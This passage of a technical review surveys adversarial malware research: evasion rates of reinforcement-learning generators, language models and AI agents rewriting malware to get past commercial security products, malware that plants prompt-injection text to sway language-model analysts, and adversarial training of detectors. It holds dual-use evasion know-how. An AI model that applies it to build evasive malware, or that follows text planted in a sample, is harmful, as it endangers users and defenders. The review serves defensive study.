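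Retraining the detector also worked better against MAB-Malware than it had against MalGAN. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) used MAB-Malware to attack random forests, the kind of model that Hu and Tan had retrained ten times without success. At first, MAB-Malware evaded them 77% to 96% of the time, depending on the malware family, with an average of 16 to 31 queries. After three to five rounds of retraining on all the altered files found so far, the evasion rate fell to between 0% and 1.9%. The test was small, with 250 malicious files per family, and each detector had to recognise only one family. Still, it suggests that MalGAN kept evading retrained detectors because it could combine features at will, and that a generator limited to a fixed set of changes to real files can run out of ways to evade the detector.

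### Comparing published evasion rates

Many other generators followed, and their reported evasion rates rose quickly. *MERLIN* (2022) compared two learning algorithms on the same task; one evaded EMBER 67% of the time and the other 74.2%. *Combining Generators of Adversarial Malware Examples to Increase Evasion Rate* (2023) cites a 2022 agent by Kozák and colleagues that evaded a tree-based detector in 68.6% of cases. Košťál and Jureček collect further results, including those for AMG, which was designed to produce only working files, and for the more recent MalwareTotal.

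| Generator | EMBER or a similar tree model | MalConv |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | 10–24% | – |
| AMG | 54% | 11% |
| Kozák and colleagues | 69% | 13% |
| MERLIN | 67–74% | 100% |
| MAB-Malware | 74% | 98% |
| MalwareTotal | 99% | – |

The table does not reliably show which generator is best. MalConv looks almost defenceless in two rows and fairly robust in two others. AMG's figure is low because its agent trained against EMBER and was then used on MalConv, but the contrast between Kozák's agent and MERLIN must come from differences in files, permitted changes, query limits or versions of the detector. GAMMA's evasion rate against EMBER also differed between studies, at 50% in tests by Song and colleagues and 74% in tests by MalwareTotal's developers.

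Even the ranking of the generators can differ between papers. In *MAB-Malware*, Anderson's agent did worse than GAMMA, but in *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023), an agent of Anderson's type had a significantly higher evasion rate than the other generators tested. MalwareTotal's lead is also hard to interpret. According to Košťál and Jureček, it supports most of the changes found in all the generators they tested, so its lead may come from having more options rather than from learning to use them better.

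Query counts are no easier to compare, because studies count different things. Anderson's agent makes at most ten changes to a new file, but its training could take up to 50,000 queries. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020), which presents GAMMA, puts the average for training at only about 1,600. That figure may come from misreading the number of evasive files as the number of queries. Anderson's four agents found an average of about 1,670 evasive files in training, but the detector had to judge the file after every change. MAB-Malware has no separate training phase, but it learns from each file, so later files benefit from queries made for earlier ones. It also uses extra queries to remove superfluous changes. For a defender who wants to detect an attack from its queries, the total matters more than the average per successful file.

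None of these comparisons includes MalGAN, which outputs a feature list rather than a file. Reinforcement learning has a clear advantage in realism, provided that someone checks whether the altered files still work. It can also work with far fewer queries than the million or so that MalGAN seems to have needed. MalGAN's higher evasion rates come from an easier task, so they are little evidence of which method is stronger.

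### Transferring files and transferring policies

A generator is more dangerous if its results carry over to a detector it has never queried. The evidence from Windows research models is mixed. Song and colleagues found that over 80% of the files that evaded one of their two detectors also evaded the other, even though the two use different features and kinds of model, possibly because one kind of change accounted for most of the successes against both. But AMG's evasion rate dropped from 54% on EMBER to 11% on MalConv, which suggests that an agent can also learn weaknesses specific to one detector.

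*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes transferring finished files from transferring the policy that produced them. The REPLICANT agent trains on a substitute detector that the attacker owns and can query without limit. It learns which change to make next and when a query to the target is worthwhile, since every change and every failed query reduces its reward. The target returns only a verdict and allows 20 queries per file.

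The study covered Android malware, seven kinds of detector and three feature sets, which gave 1,764 combinations of substitute and target. Finished files that evaded the substitute also evaded the target 43.3% of the time on average. When the agent applied its policy directly to the target and kept adjusting the file after each rejection, it succeeded 78.8% of the time. Its success rate passed that of the finished files within three queries on average.

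| Difference between substitute and target | Transferred policy | Transferred files |
|---|---|---|
| Training data only | 96.6% | 59.4% |
| Kind of detector | 87.4% | 44.7% |
| Feature set | 78.8% | 42.5% |
| Kind of detector, feature set and training period | 73.0% | 41.3% |

A policy can try again after a wrong guess, but a finished file has only one chance to evade detection, so tests that only transfer finished files may seriously underestimate an attacker who can make even a few queries. The policy also did better than the files when the feature sets differed, so the attacker doesn't need the exact knowledge of features that MalGAN assumed.

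REPLICANT's rates also have limits, because McFadden and colleagues calculated the effect of each change from its known effect on the features and did not run the altered apps. The changes come from earlier studies, including the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, and even the repaired version of that attack broke some of the apps it altered. Drift also helps the attacker a good deal. The average rate was 70.0% on malware from the detector's training year, 78.7% on malware from the year after and 95.4% on malware from three years after.

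### How much learning adds to random changes

A generator consists of a set of possible changes and a strategy for choosing among them. If the changes are powerful enough, almost any strategy will succeed, so a high evasion rate is little evidence that learning helped. The obvious control is to choose at random from the same changes.

Many studies lack a convincing control of this kind. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers that applied deep reinforcement learning to security problems, including malware. In 15 of them, the evidence did not clearly show that the trained agent improved on what its environment made possible anyway, and in another 18 it showed this only in part. Six of the 15 acknowledged the problem but did not try to resolve it. The team also ran a malware experiment in which agents edited records of a program's behaviour. Trained agents could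 do better than random ones, but the random baseline was "already strong". Agents that could see the detector's internal state did not reliably beat those that could not.

This fits the results of Anderson's agents, both in the original study and when Song and colleagues re-ran them. Košťál and Jureček report that random changes matched or beat the trained agents of both Anderson and AMG on commercial antivirus engines.

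Song and colleagues also ran the control on their own system, comparing the bandit with random choice and with a tree search, which explores promising sequences of changes step by step. All three methods used the same set of changes. The bandit did much better than random choice, which suggests that learning can help, but the more elaborate tree search barely improved on random choice. Much of the bandit's advantage probably comes from remembering which content has worked before, a modest kind of learning that Anderson's agent lacked.

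*REPLICANT* makes the largest comparison so far and gives every attacker the same set of possible changes and the same limit of 20 queries. Three of its competitors are published Android attacks. They start a new search for each file, and in this comparison they used the substitute's scores to guide it. EvadeDroid makes random changes and keeps those that lower the score, while AdvDroidZero searches through a tree of options.

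| Strategy | Evasion rate, substitute closely matches target | Evasion rate, all combinations | Average queries, all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 78.8% | 7.4 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues | 77.7% | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| AdvDroidZero | 61.5% | 61.5% | 10.6 |
| Random changes | 62.6% | 59.4% | 10.4 |
| EvadeDroid | 69.7% | 56.6% | 11.7 |

Across all combinations, random changes reached three quarters of REPLICANT's evasion rate and roughly equalled two of the published attacks, so most of the danger came from the set of available changes. But learning added 19 percentage points on average, and 34 when the substitute resembled the target, far more than in Anderson's experiment. McFadden and colleagues also adapted five earlier reinforcement-learning designs, including those of MAB-Malware and MERLIN. These trailed REPLICANT by between 5.6 and 22.2 points, which puts the weakest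 at about 57%, slightly below random changes. All five were built for Windows malware, and McFadden's team had a competing design, so the adapted versions may not have performed at their best.

Results varied much more between detectors than the averages suggest. Random changes evaded RAMDA, a neural-network detector, 82.6% of the time, so a learned attack had little room to improve. DRMD, a detector trained by reinforcement learning, looked robust by comparison. Random changes evaded it 16.8% of the time and the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues 25.2%, but REPLICANT, trained on a substitute detector of the same kind, evaded it 90.2% of the time. Random search is an easy way to find out that a detector is weak, but a low evasion rate, as with DRMD, doesn't show that the detector is strong.

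## Language models that rewrite malicious code

Generators such as MAB-Malware and REPLICANT choose from changes that their designers programmed in advance, and they need a detector's output to learn which ones work. Because a language model has been trained on a vast amount of ordinary software, it can write changes that nobody specified in advance, in code that looks human-written, without training against any particular detector.

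Using a language model to rewrite malware could remove two weaknesses of the earlier generators. An agent trained on one detector may learn flaws that other detectors don't share, as AMG's agent seems to have done. A generator with a fixed set of changes can also run out of ones that work once the defender retrains the detector, as MAB-Malware did against random forests. The drawback is that language models are less reliable. Designers try to limit a fixed set to changes that keep the program working, while a language model may rewrite a function incorrectly without any sign of the error.

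### LAMLAD: two language models and a feature list

*LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (Lan and Nait-Abdesselam, 2025) presents LAMLAD, an attack that alters the list of items Drebin records for an Android app. One language model adds an item to a malicious app's list. A second model, which is not told what has changed, classifies the list as malware or harmless and generates an explanation. If the classification is malware, the first model receives the explanation and either adds another item or replaces the latest one. They repeat this until the second model classifies the list as harmless, or for at most ten attempts. LAMLAD only then submits the list to the target detector.

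LAMLAD is therefore a transfer attack that uses a language model as a substitute for the detector. The attacker has to know which features the detector uses but doesn't need its training data or any of its outputs. The average of about three attempts per app counts exchanges between the two language models, so it can't be compared with the query counts of earlier generators.

Lan and Nait-Abdesselam attacked a linear model, a tree model and a neural network, all trained on Drebin's features. Before the attack, each detected about 97% of the malware, with false alarm rates between 2.1% and 3.4%. LAMLAD worked best with Gemini-2.0-Flash in both roles, reaching evasion rates of 96.7% to 97.5%. With GPT-4o in both roles, the rates were 86% to 91%, slightly below those of an older attack called HIV. EvadeDroid's largely random search reached 80% to 85%, which was 12 to 17 points below the best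 version of LAMLAD. That gap is a little smaller than the average advantage REPLICANT gained by learning instead of making random changes. Retraining the detectors on altered lists weakened LAMLAD but did not stop it.

Nobody built or ran the altered apps. Lan and Nait-Abdesselam argue that the malware keeps its function because the attack only adds features. They don't account for side-effect features, so the evasion rate, like MalGAN's, is only an upper bound.

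The number of additions is also surprisingly small. Each attempt lengthens the list by at most one item, so a typical success took about three additions, whereas Scano and colleagues altered an average of 21 features to get their apps past Drebin. One possible reason is a copying error. The first model writes out the whole list at every attempt, and the published algorithm does not check that all the original items are still there. If the model accidentally dropped a suspicious item, the score would fall in a way that no real app could reproduce.

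### Rewriting the program itself

A language model can also work on source code, which avoids the problem of turning a feature list back into a program. *LLMalMorph* (Akil, Li and colleagues, 2025) started from the source code of ten Windows malware programs. An open model with 22 billion parameters rewrote them one function at a time, following six kinds of general instruction and receiving no feedback from any detector. It produced 618 variants. A researcher spent 13.7 hours repairing code that would not compile, an average of just over a minute per variant.

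Akil and colleagues submitted the variants to VirusTotal. For 449 of them (73%), fewer engines raised an alarm than for the original program. The average share of engines that raised an alarm fell from 72% to 41% for the simplest program and by 10 to 15 percentage points for several others. For most of the programs, more than half of the engines still caught the average variant. The reduction may still help an attacker, because a victim usually runs only one antivirus product.

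The evidence on learned detectors is thinner. Akil and colleagues set up three, each with a threshold for a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Two missed all ten original programs and the third caught four, so the results come from one detector and four programs. The highest success rate, 91%, comes from one of 24 combinations of program and instruction. In 15 of the 24, no variant evaded the detector.

To check whether each variant still behaved like the original program, Akil and colleagues ran both in a sandbox and recorded the system functions they called. They took the longest series of calls that the two made in the same order and divided its length by the number of calls in the original. A variant passed if the result was at least 0.96. Among variants flagged by fewer VirusTotal engines than the original, the share that passed ranged from 20% to 86% across programs and averaged about half.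 This measure can reject a variant that does the same damage through different system functions, and it can accept one that makes the right calls with the wrong data.

Some evidence suggests that a language model's changes generalise as well as those of a targeted search. Akil and colleagues ran MalGuise, which optimises its changes against a chosen detector, on the four programs that the third detector had caught, and it got three of them past that detector. On VirusTotal, however, 62% to 78% of engines flagged MalGuise's variants, while the averages for the language model's variants were 63% to 72%. Four programs are too few to show more than a rough similarity between the two methods.

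### How much the variants differ

A language model could also help an attacker by making every copy of a program different, so that recognising one copy doesn't help a defender recognise the next. Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026), in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, had the commercial model Claude Opus 4.6 write the same four-part data-stealing program 200 times. The instructions for half of the copies described only what the program should do, while those for the rest also asked for code unlike the earlier versions. Automated tests checked that each part worked, and each program cost between $0.41 and $0.73 on average.

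When the instructions asked for novelty, the code varied so much that a standard clustering method could not group 88% to 93% of the versions for three of the four parts. Yet simple signatures, of the kind antivirus products used before machine learning, caught every version. For each part, at most three short sequences of code matched all 100 versions written under the same instructions. The versions shared these sequences because the parts had to connect to one another in a fixed way.

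Hortea and colleagues had prescribed those connections, and they chose the signatures with access to all the copies. Malware with a different structure might be harder to match. The experiment also did not include a learned malware detector. It does show that code can look very different under one measure and remain easy to recognise under another, so variety alone is weak evidence of evasion.

Variety is also little use if the programs don't work. Hortea and colleagues tried seven small models on one part of the task. The best, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced code that passed the tests in 5% of attempts. Its versions differed from one another more than Claude's did, but the researchers attribute this to errors in the code.

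### Agents against commercial products

In the most realistic of these experiments, *BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026), AI agents built malware and tested it against six commercial endpoint security products, which scan files and also watch what programs do as they run. Each agent received a ready-made malicious payload and had to write a program that would carry and start it. The agents did not alter the payload itself.

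The function check was stricter than in any of the studies above. Each program first had to work on an unprotected Windows machine. Then, on a protected machine, it had to keep running for more than a minute, contact the researchers' server, carry out a command and transfer files in both directions.

Yuan and colleagues tested five inexpensive models with three payloads against six security products, for a total of 90 runs. In 71 runs (79%), the agent produced a program that passed every check. The payloads' standard versions passed in 3 of 18 tests. The weakest product let a program through in all 15 of its runs, and the strongest did so in 5. One to four weeks later, after the products had been given a day to update, 62 of the 71 programs still worked.

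A program passed if the product did not block or terminate it, even if the product raised an alert. Yuan and colleagues chose this rule partly because the products report alerts inconsistently. In a company whose staff respond to alerts, the staff might have stopped some of the 71 programs. The 79% is the failure rate for automatic blocking, and the detectors' miss rate may be lower.

The agents also had a library of published evasion techniques. Yuan and colleagues measured the library's effect with two of the models, and separately varied how much the agents learned about failed attempts.

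| Condition | GLM-5.3 Flash | DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Library, detailed feedback | 15 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Library, told only pass or fail | 14 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| Library, first test against the product only | 14 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| No library, detailed feedback | 9 of 18 | 13 of 18 |

The library made more difference than the feedback. In 50 of the 71 successful runs, the agents relied on the same known technique, so most adapted existing methods rather than inventing new ones. As with earlier generators, much of the success came from the changes available to them. But without the library, when the agents had only their own knowledge and what they could find by searching, they still succeeded in at least half of the runs.

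With feedback, one to three more runs in 18 succeeded, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 71 successful runs, 58 needed only one test against the product, so a defender watching for repeated queries would have little to detect here.

### What has turned up in the field

Field data are much less alarming. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 malware samples with some link to AI. Only 12 (3%) had appeared on customers' protected computers. Most of the rest were demonstrations, tests by security teams, or ordinary malware that used the name of an AI product as bait. Unit 42 reports that the company's products detected all 12 by the same methods that catch conventional malware, and that AI had changed how the code was written but not how it behaved.

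Even the 12 were not all written by AI. One was included only because it arrived alongside AI-themed lures. Most were versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program that several researchers believe a language model helped to write. The developer produced these versions within six days in January 2025, which Unit 42 takes as a sign of AI assistance. (Unit 42 counts seven versions in its text but lists eight.)

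The count is weak evidence about the present. The data from customers' computers end in June 2025, more than a year before the *BypassGym* runs, and Palo Alto's product was not among the six in that test. Code written by a language model may carry no mark of its origin, so a collection of known AI-linked malware will miss such programs. A company's own records also omit whatever its products failed to notice.

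Arctic Wolf, another security company, has seen criminals use language models to turn broken prototypes into usable malware faster than they could alone. Yuan and colleagues cite a case Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which someone with only basic programming skills used one of its models to develop and sell ransomware designed to evade detection. Criminals get this kind of help before they release the malware, so the finished file may contain nothing that links it to AI.

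Malware that calls a language model while it runs is easier to identify. Yuan and colleagues mention two examples from 2025. Google's threat researchers found that PROMPTFLUX prompted Gemini to rewrite its code, and Ukraine's computer emergency team found that LAMEHUG used a model to generate commands for reconnaissance and data theft. Securitricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026), a summary of an earlier Unit 42 investigation, describes two more samples. One used a model to assess whether a computer was safe to infect, but the other's connection to the model did not work. A report that malware contains calls to a language model is therefore weak evidence that it evades detection any better.

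### Malware aimed at AI analysts

Some malware now carries text meant to mislead AI systems that analyse it. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) reports that Cisco's research group Talos found 84 such samples in four malware families between January 2025 and July 2026, and that the most effective techniques swayed the analysis in about 35% of test runs. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early sample whose text failed to mislead some language models. The security company ESET has also reported malware of this kind.

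These attacks are possible because the detector is a language model. In a conventional detector, a sentence inside a file is data that can affect the score only through the weights learned in training. A language model receives both its instructions and the file's contents as text, so it may follow a sentence in the file as if it were an instruction. This weakness also matters for language models that monitor AI agents. The attacker doesn't need to know the detector's features or query it, and one text might work against many models. But Fetterman points out that the text has to be readable, so a defender can search for it.

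In *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026) measured how planted text affects language models that answer set questions with a probability instead of written text. Conventional analysis tools summarised each Windows program for the models. The researchers planted 14 texts in the summaries, including false claims that a file was harmless. When they asked one model directly whether a file was malicious, the planted text moved 70.5% of its verdicts on malware towards "harmless", though not always far enough to reverse them. When they asked it 32 narrower questions about the program's behaviour, only 11% of its answers moved in that direction.

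Asking narrower questions did not solve the problem, because a second model combined the answers and many small shifts added up. The table compares four ways of using the same language model, with thresholds set for a false alarm rate of about 1%.

| Basis of the verdict | Malware caught, clean summaries | With planted text | With planted text and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct question | 6.5% | 0% | – |
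| 32 narrow questions | 59.5% | 1.5% | – |
| The model's internal representation of the summary | 88.0% | 72.0% | 33.0% |
| Narrow questions and internal representation | 89.5% | 52.0% | 28.0% |

The last column shows the results of adding a filter as a defence. The filter recognised all 14 planted texts and added a warning to the summary, but detection fell further. It also raised warnings on some ordinary files, more often on harmless ones than on malware. The trained parts of the detector therefore treated a warning as a sign that the file was harmless. Basciano and colleagues recommend showing the warning to a human analyst and keeping it out of the text that the model reads.

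Basciano and colleagues planted the text in summaries and did not build altered programs. This limitation matters less than in most feature-space attacks, because text that never runs should not affect what a program does. They also cite an earlier attack, ALIBI, in which planted text reversed 30 of 35 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Fetterman recommends building analysis systems that treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. That would not protect a language model against ordinary evasion. The second model in LAMLAD was in effect a malware detector. When it could consult Android's documentation, the Gemini version caught 97.8% of unaltered malware, with a false alarm rate of 1.8%. The attack only added features to the list and planted no instructions, but within 20 attempts the models in that role had classified more than 99% of the malicious apps as harmless.

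## Adversarial training of malware detectors

Retraining a detector on a generator's output did not stop MalGAN, but it almost stopped MAB-Malware. Adversarial training does this retraining throughout the training process, so that the detector learns from attacks on its current weaknesses. Researchers have proposed many defences against altered inputs and later broken most of them. *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) describes adversarial training as the main one that has lasted. On malware, adversarial training has given anything from almost complete protection to almost none, depending largely on how closely the test attacks resemble those used in training.

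### The min-max formula

Ordinary training adjusts a detector's parameters to make its average error on labelled examples as small as possible. Adversarial training minimises the average error that remains after an attacker has altered each example in the most damaging way:

min over *θ*: E[ max over *x′* in *P*(*x*): *L*(*f*(*x′*, *θ*), *y*) ]

Here *x* is the feature list of a program in the training data, and *y* is its correct label, 1 for malware and 0 for harmless software. *P*(*x*) is the set of altered versions that the defender expects an attacker could make, and *x′* is one of them. The detector, with parameters *θ*, gives this version the score *f*(*x′*, *θ*), and the loss *L* measures how far the score is from the correct label. The inner maximum finds the version with the highest loss. E averages these losses over the training data, and the outer minimum searches for the parameters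 that make the average smallest.

A common loss for a malicious program is −ln *f*, where *f* is the detector's score, so the loss is close to 0 when the score is close to 1. Suppose a detector gives a malicious program a score of 0.95, but an attacker can produce a version that scores 0.10. The loss is 0.05 for the original and 2.30 for the altered version. Ordinary training uses only the loss on the original, so it barely changes the detector even though the attacker can easily evade it. *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) uses a weighted sum of the two losses, *λ* times the loss on the altered version plus (1 − *λ*) times the loss on the original. The weight *λ* is usually 0.5, which gives a loss of 1.18 in this example.

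One round of training has five steps:

1. Draw a small batch of labelled programs from the training data.
2. Attack the detector as it currently stands, searching *P*(*x*) for the version of each program with the highest loss.
3. Give each altered version the same label as its original, since altered malware is still malware.
4. Calculate the loss on the originals and the altered versions, and adjust *θ* slightly to reduce it.
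5. Return to the first step with a new batch and the adjusted detector.

Lucas and colleagues used batches of eight files, four original and four altered, and needed about 55,000 batches for one pass through their data. The attack has to start over in each round because an alteration that fooled the detector earlier may no longer work.

Many malware studies have used a simpler method called adversarial retraining, as Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*. In this method, researchers attack a finished detector with altered samples, add those samples to the training data and train again. The detector then learns to resist attacks on its earlier version.

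Even the full formula gives no protection against alterations outside *P*(*x*), and a real search rarely finds the true maximum. If the search in step 2 is weak, the calculated loss is too low and the detector learns to resist a weak attack.

### Why the search is harder for programs than for images

For images, the search can use the gradient of the loss to shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, which takes a fraction of a second. Applying this method to programs presents three difficulties.

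Changes to a program are discrete. An Android app either requests a permission or does not, but following the slope may mean raising that feature from 0 to 0.3, so the attack has to round the value to 0 or 1. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) measured how much the rounding matters. One standard attack on an undefended neural network succeeded 100% of the time with their rounding method and 49% of the time with the best older method. A defender who used the older rounding in step 2 would be training against an attack that succeeds about half as often as it could.

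The slope also does not reflect whether the altered program would work, so a defender who follows it may train the detector to resist attacks that cannot happen.

The third difficulty is computing time. Bostani and colleagues could alter a feature list in 0.002 to 0.09 seconds, but attacks that produce a real Android app take more than 200 seconds per app. Adversarial training needs new examples in every round, so each of the three teams had to find a faster substitute for the full attack.

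| Study | Cost of the full attack | Substitute | Cost after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas and colleagues | 4,424 seconds per file, or 31 years for one pass through the data | Shorter searches, faster code and more than 140 parallel processes | 1 to 10 days per pass |
| Tsingenopoulos and colleagues | 150 seconds to run each altered file, or about 7 years of training | Edits to records of the program's behaviour | 45 hours of training |
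| Bostani and colleagues | More than 200 seconds per app | Working out in advance how each change affects the features | About 1 second per app, or 15 hours per pass for a neural network |

These shortcuts can weaken the inner step. A shorter search may stop before it finds the worst version, and an edited record is useful only if a working program could have produced it.

### Early attempts

In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), Grosse, Papernot and colleagues trained neural networks on Drebin's features and attacked them by adding features to malicious apps. Up to 85% of the altered apps evaded detection. They then trained some of the networks a little further on 20, 100 or 250 altered apps and attacked them again.

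The results depended on how much malware the original training batches contained. For a network trained on batches with 30% malware, adding 100 altered samples lowered the evasion rate from 73% to 67%, but adding 250 raised it to as much as 79%. With 50% malware, adding 20 or 100 samples made almost no difference, and adding 250 lowered the rate from 69% to 68%.

Grosse and colleagues concluded that retraining consistently helped, but these figures don't fully support that. They tried only one round and recommended repeating the process with new samples each time, which might have prevented the reversal at 250 samples. All of the samples came from attacks on the old network, so the retrained one may have learned to recognise old alterations while developing new weaknesses.

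They also tested two other defences. Training on fewer features usually made evasion easier because each remaining feature had more influence on the score. In the worst case, the evasion rate rose from about 62% to 99%. Distillation, in which a second network learns from the first one's probabilities instead of plain labels, lowered the evasion rate to around 40%, but the distilled networks missed more unaltered malware.

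*Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili et al., 2018) applied the min-max formula to malware. Its *P*(*x*) contains only lists of 0s and 1s that preserve the malware's function, and the inner step searches by switching individual features. This made preserving function part of the training objective, although the search still took place in feature space.

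### Training on altered Windows files

Lucas and colleagues made adversarial training practical for detectors that read a file's raw bytes. They started with a version of MalConv that caught 96% of malware at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. They used 278,316 Windows files from 2020, labeling a file malicious if at least 40 antivirus engines had flagged it and harmless if none had, and excluding the doubtful cases in between. They prepared 126,009 of the files for alteration, compared with 200 in earlier work.

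The study used three attacks that produce working programs. In-Place Replacement (IPR) and Displacement (Disp) change a program's code without changing what it does, and Disp also inserts filler chosen to mislead the detector. The attack by Kreuk and colleagues adds misleading content that never runs. A fourth method, Greedy, overwrites the bytes that most influence the detector's score. This breaks the program, so the method is useless to an attacker, but a defender can still train on the result.

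The test was demanding because each attack used full knowledge of the hardened detector and made up to 200 attempts to get each of 100 malicious files, none of them in the training data, past it. In training, IPR and Disp had stopped after at most ten attempts. Lucas and colleagues also reset every detector's threshold to keep the false alarm rate at 0.1%, so no detector could look robust merely by flagging more files.

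| Attack used in training | Evasion rate, Disp | Evasion rate, IPR | Evasion rate, Kreuk | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96% |
| Disp | 14% | 15% | 65% | 95% |
| IPR | 81% | 10% | 83% | 95% |
| Kreuk | 66% | 16% | 30% | 90% |
| Greedy | 67% | 22% | 54% | 86% |
| Disp, IPR and Kreuk | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91% |

The rows for Disp and IPR average several versions of the training. The best single result came from training on the longest Disp searches the team could run, which cut Disp's evasion rate from 90% to 5%. At best, training cut IPR's evasion rate from 26% to 6% and Kreuk's from 84% to 30%.

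These results are for types of attack that the detector had trained on, but the test attacks were more persistent and sometimes made larger changes. Detectors trained on files enlarged by 1% also resisted attacks that enlarged files by up to 5%. A defender therefore doesn't need to train on attacks as strong as the attacker's, at least within one type of attack.

Training on one type of attack protected unevenly against the others. Training on Disp helped against IPR and, to a lesser extent, Kreuk, but training on IPR lowered Disp's evasion rate by only nine percentage points and Kreuk's by one. Lucas and colleagues attribute the difference to Disp's similarity to both other attacks. Disp changes code much as IPR does and adds optimised filler, as Kreuk does, whereas IPR adds no filler.

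Training on randomly altered files was a poor substitute for training on real attacks. Developers of image recognition models often make them more reliable by training on randomly cropped or rotated pictures, a technique called data augmentation. Lucas and colleagues tried the equivalent for malware, training on files altered at random with the same kinds of changes the attacks use. This reduced Disp's evasion rate only from 90% to 78%, compared with 13% after training on real Disp attacks of the same length. Kreuk's rate fell from 84% to 79%, and IPR's did not fall at all. Random alterations also saved little time, since a real Disp or Kreuk attack took at most 20% longer to prepare.

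Random changes have often evaded detectors nearly as well as trained generators have, but they seem to help less as training data. An attacker using them can discard the failures and needs only one success. Data augmentation trains the detector on all the random variants, most of which would not have fooled it anyway.

Training on larger alterations could also make the detector worse. When Lucas and colleagues included Kreuk attacks that enlarged files by up to 5%, the share of unaltered malware caught fell from 96% to 17%, and all three attacks succeeded about 94% of the time. The detector separated harmless files from malware so poorly that keeping false alarms at 0.1% required a very permissive threshold. Training on Greedy attacks that changed more than 1% of a file had the same effect.

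Lucas's group later reduced the computation needed for adversarial training in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (2024), which introduced GreedyBlock, an improved version of Greedy that likewise doesn't need files that work. On average, GreedyBlock used 91% less computation than earlier methods, and the detectors were 54% more robust and 7% more accurate on unaltered files. The group also developed measurements that predict which detector in a set will be the most robust. These measurements found the best one with 20% to 50% of the computation needed for a full round of attacks.

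### Hardening part of a commercial antivirus

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues worked with an antivirus company on a model that is part of the company's product. The model takes as input a report of what a program did in a sandbox, such as the files it opened and the commands it ran, rather than the program file itself. The data covered 26,200 Windows programs, about two thirds of them malicious, but all the malware came from three families.

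An agent trained by reinforcement learning attacked the model by editing these reports. It could add or replace entries where a real program could have produced the same result, but it could not remove any. After each round of attacks, the team trained the model on both the original and the edited reports. They repeated this 15 times. They then trained a new agent from scratch to attack the finished model, using reports that neither the agent nor the model had seen. This is a much better test than reusing old attacks, because the new agent can search for the remaining weaknesses.

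| Training | Evasion rate, up to 1,000 edits | Evasion rate, up to 2,000 edits | Accuracy on unedited reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Adversarial, following the slope | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| Adversarial, with the agent's edits | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

The average report has about 1,000 entries, so the attacker could in effect rewrite it. Before hardening, ten edits were often enough to evade the detector. Training on ordinary gradient-based attacks was almost useless, presumably because they explored changes the agent could not make.

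Before adversarial training, the model relied heavily on file names, which an attacker can change at will. Afterward, it relied more on registry keys and on which system functions the program had looked up. A second version of the model, which also had to name the malware family, came to depend most on system functions, the only kind of entry the agent could not replace. Adversarial training seems to have worked here by making the model rely more on evidence the attacker could not easily change.

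Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee. Suppose the attacker receives a reward of 1 for every evasion and 0 for every failure, so that its average reward equals its evasion rate. They call a model *p*-robust if the best possible attacker has an average reward of 1 − *p*, so a model that this attacker evades 2% of the time is 0.98-robust. But nobody knows whether a trained agent is the best possible attacker. Its evasion rate of 0% shows that one capable attacker failed, and a better one might still succeed.

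The guarantee also covers only the permitted edits. The team treated changes to source code, including removing suspicious behaviour, as out of scope. Malware authors usually have their own source code, and *LLMalMorph* has since shown that a language model can rewrite it with few resources.

Another limitation is that the agent edited reports and did not produce altered malware. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that this favours the defender, who only needs to know what the report of an altered program would look like, while the attacker has to build the program. They checked by hand that they could make a few such changes to running malware without breaking it. The results also include overall accuracy but no false alarm rate. Since a third of the programs were harmless, an accuracy of 99.1% could mean a false alarm rate anywhere from 0 to nearly 3%.

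### What decides whether training helps

The evidence so far conflicts on whether training examples need to be realistic. Training on slope-following changes did not help the antivirus model, but training on GreedyBlock's broken files helped more than training on functioning ones. Bostani and colleagues looked for the reasons using Rubik, a framework that varies one part of adversarial training at a time. They trained more than 1,000 Android detectors and ran more than 3,000 evaluations, which took over six months.

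To compare detectors that start from different levels, they measure how much of the possible improvement the training achieves. If a detector catches *R*<sub>v</sub> percent of altered malware before adversarial training and *R*<sub>h</sub> percent afterwards, the relative gain is

100 × (*R*<sub>h</sub> − *R*<sub>v</sub>) / (100 − *R*<sub>v</sub>).

A detector that improves from 80% to 90% and one that improves from 20% to 60% both have a relative gain of 50%, because each closed half of its gap to 100%.

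Neural networks could usually learn from attacked examples without getting worse at ordinary detection, but linear models often could not. On Drebin's features, training with a strong feature-space attack lowered a linear model's F1 score from 86.1 to 72.6 (out of 100), while a neural network's score stayed at about 89. A linear model is not flexible enough to fit new attacks without losing some of what it had already learned.

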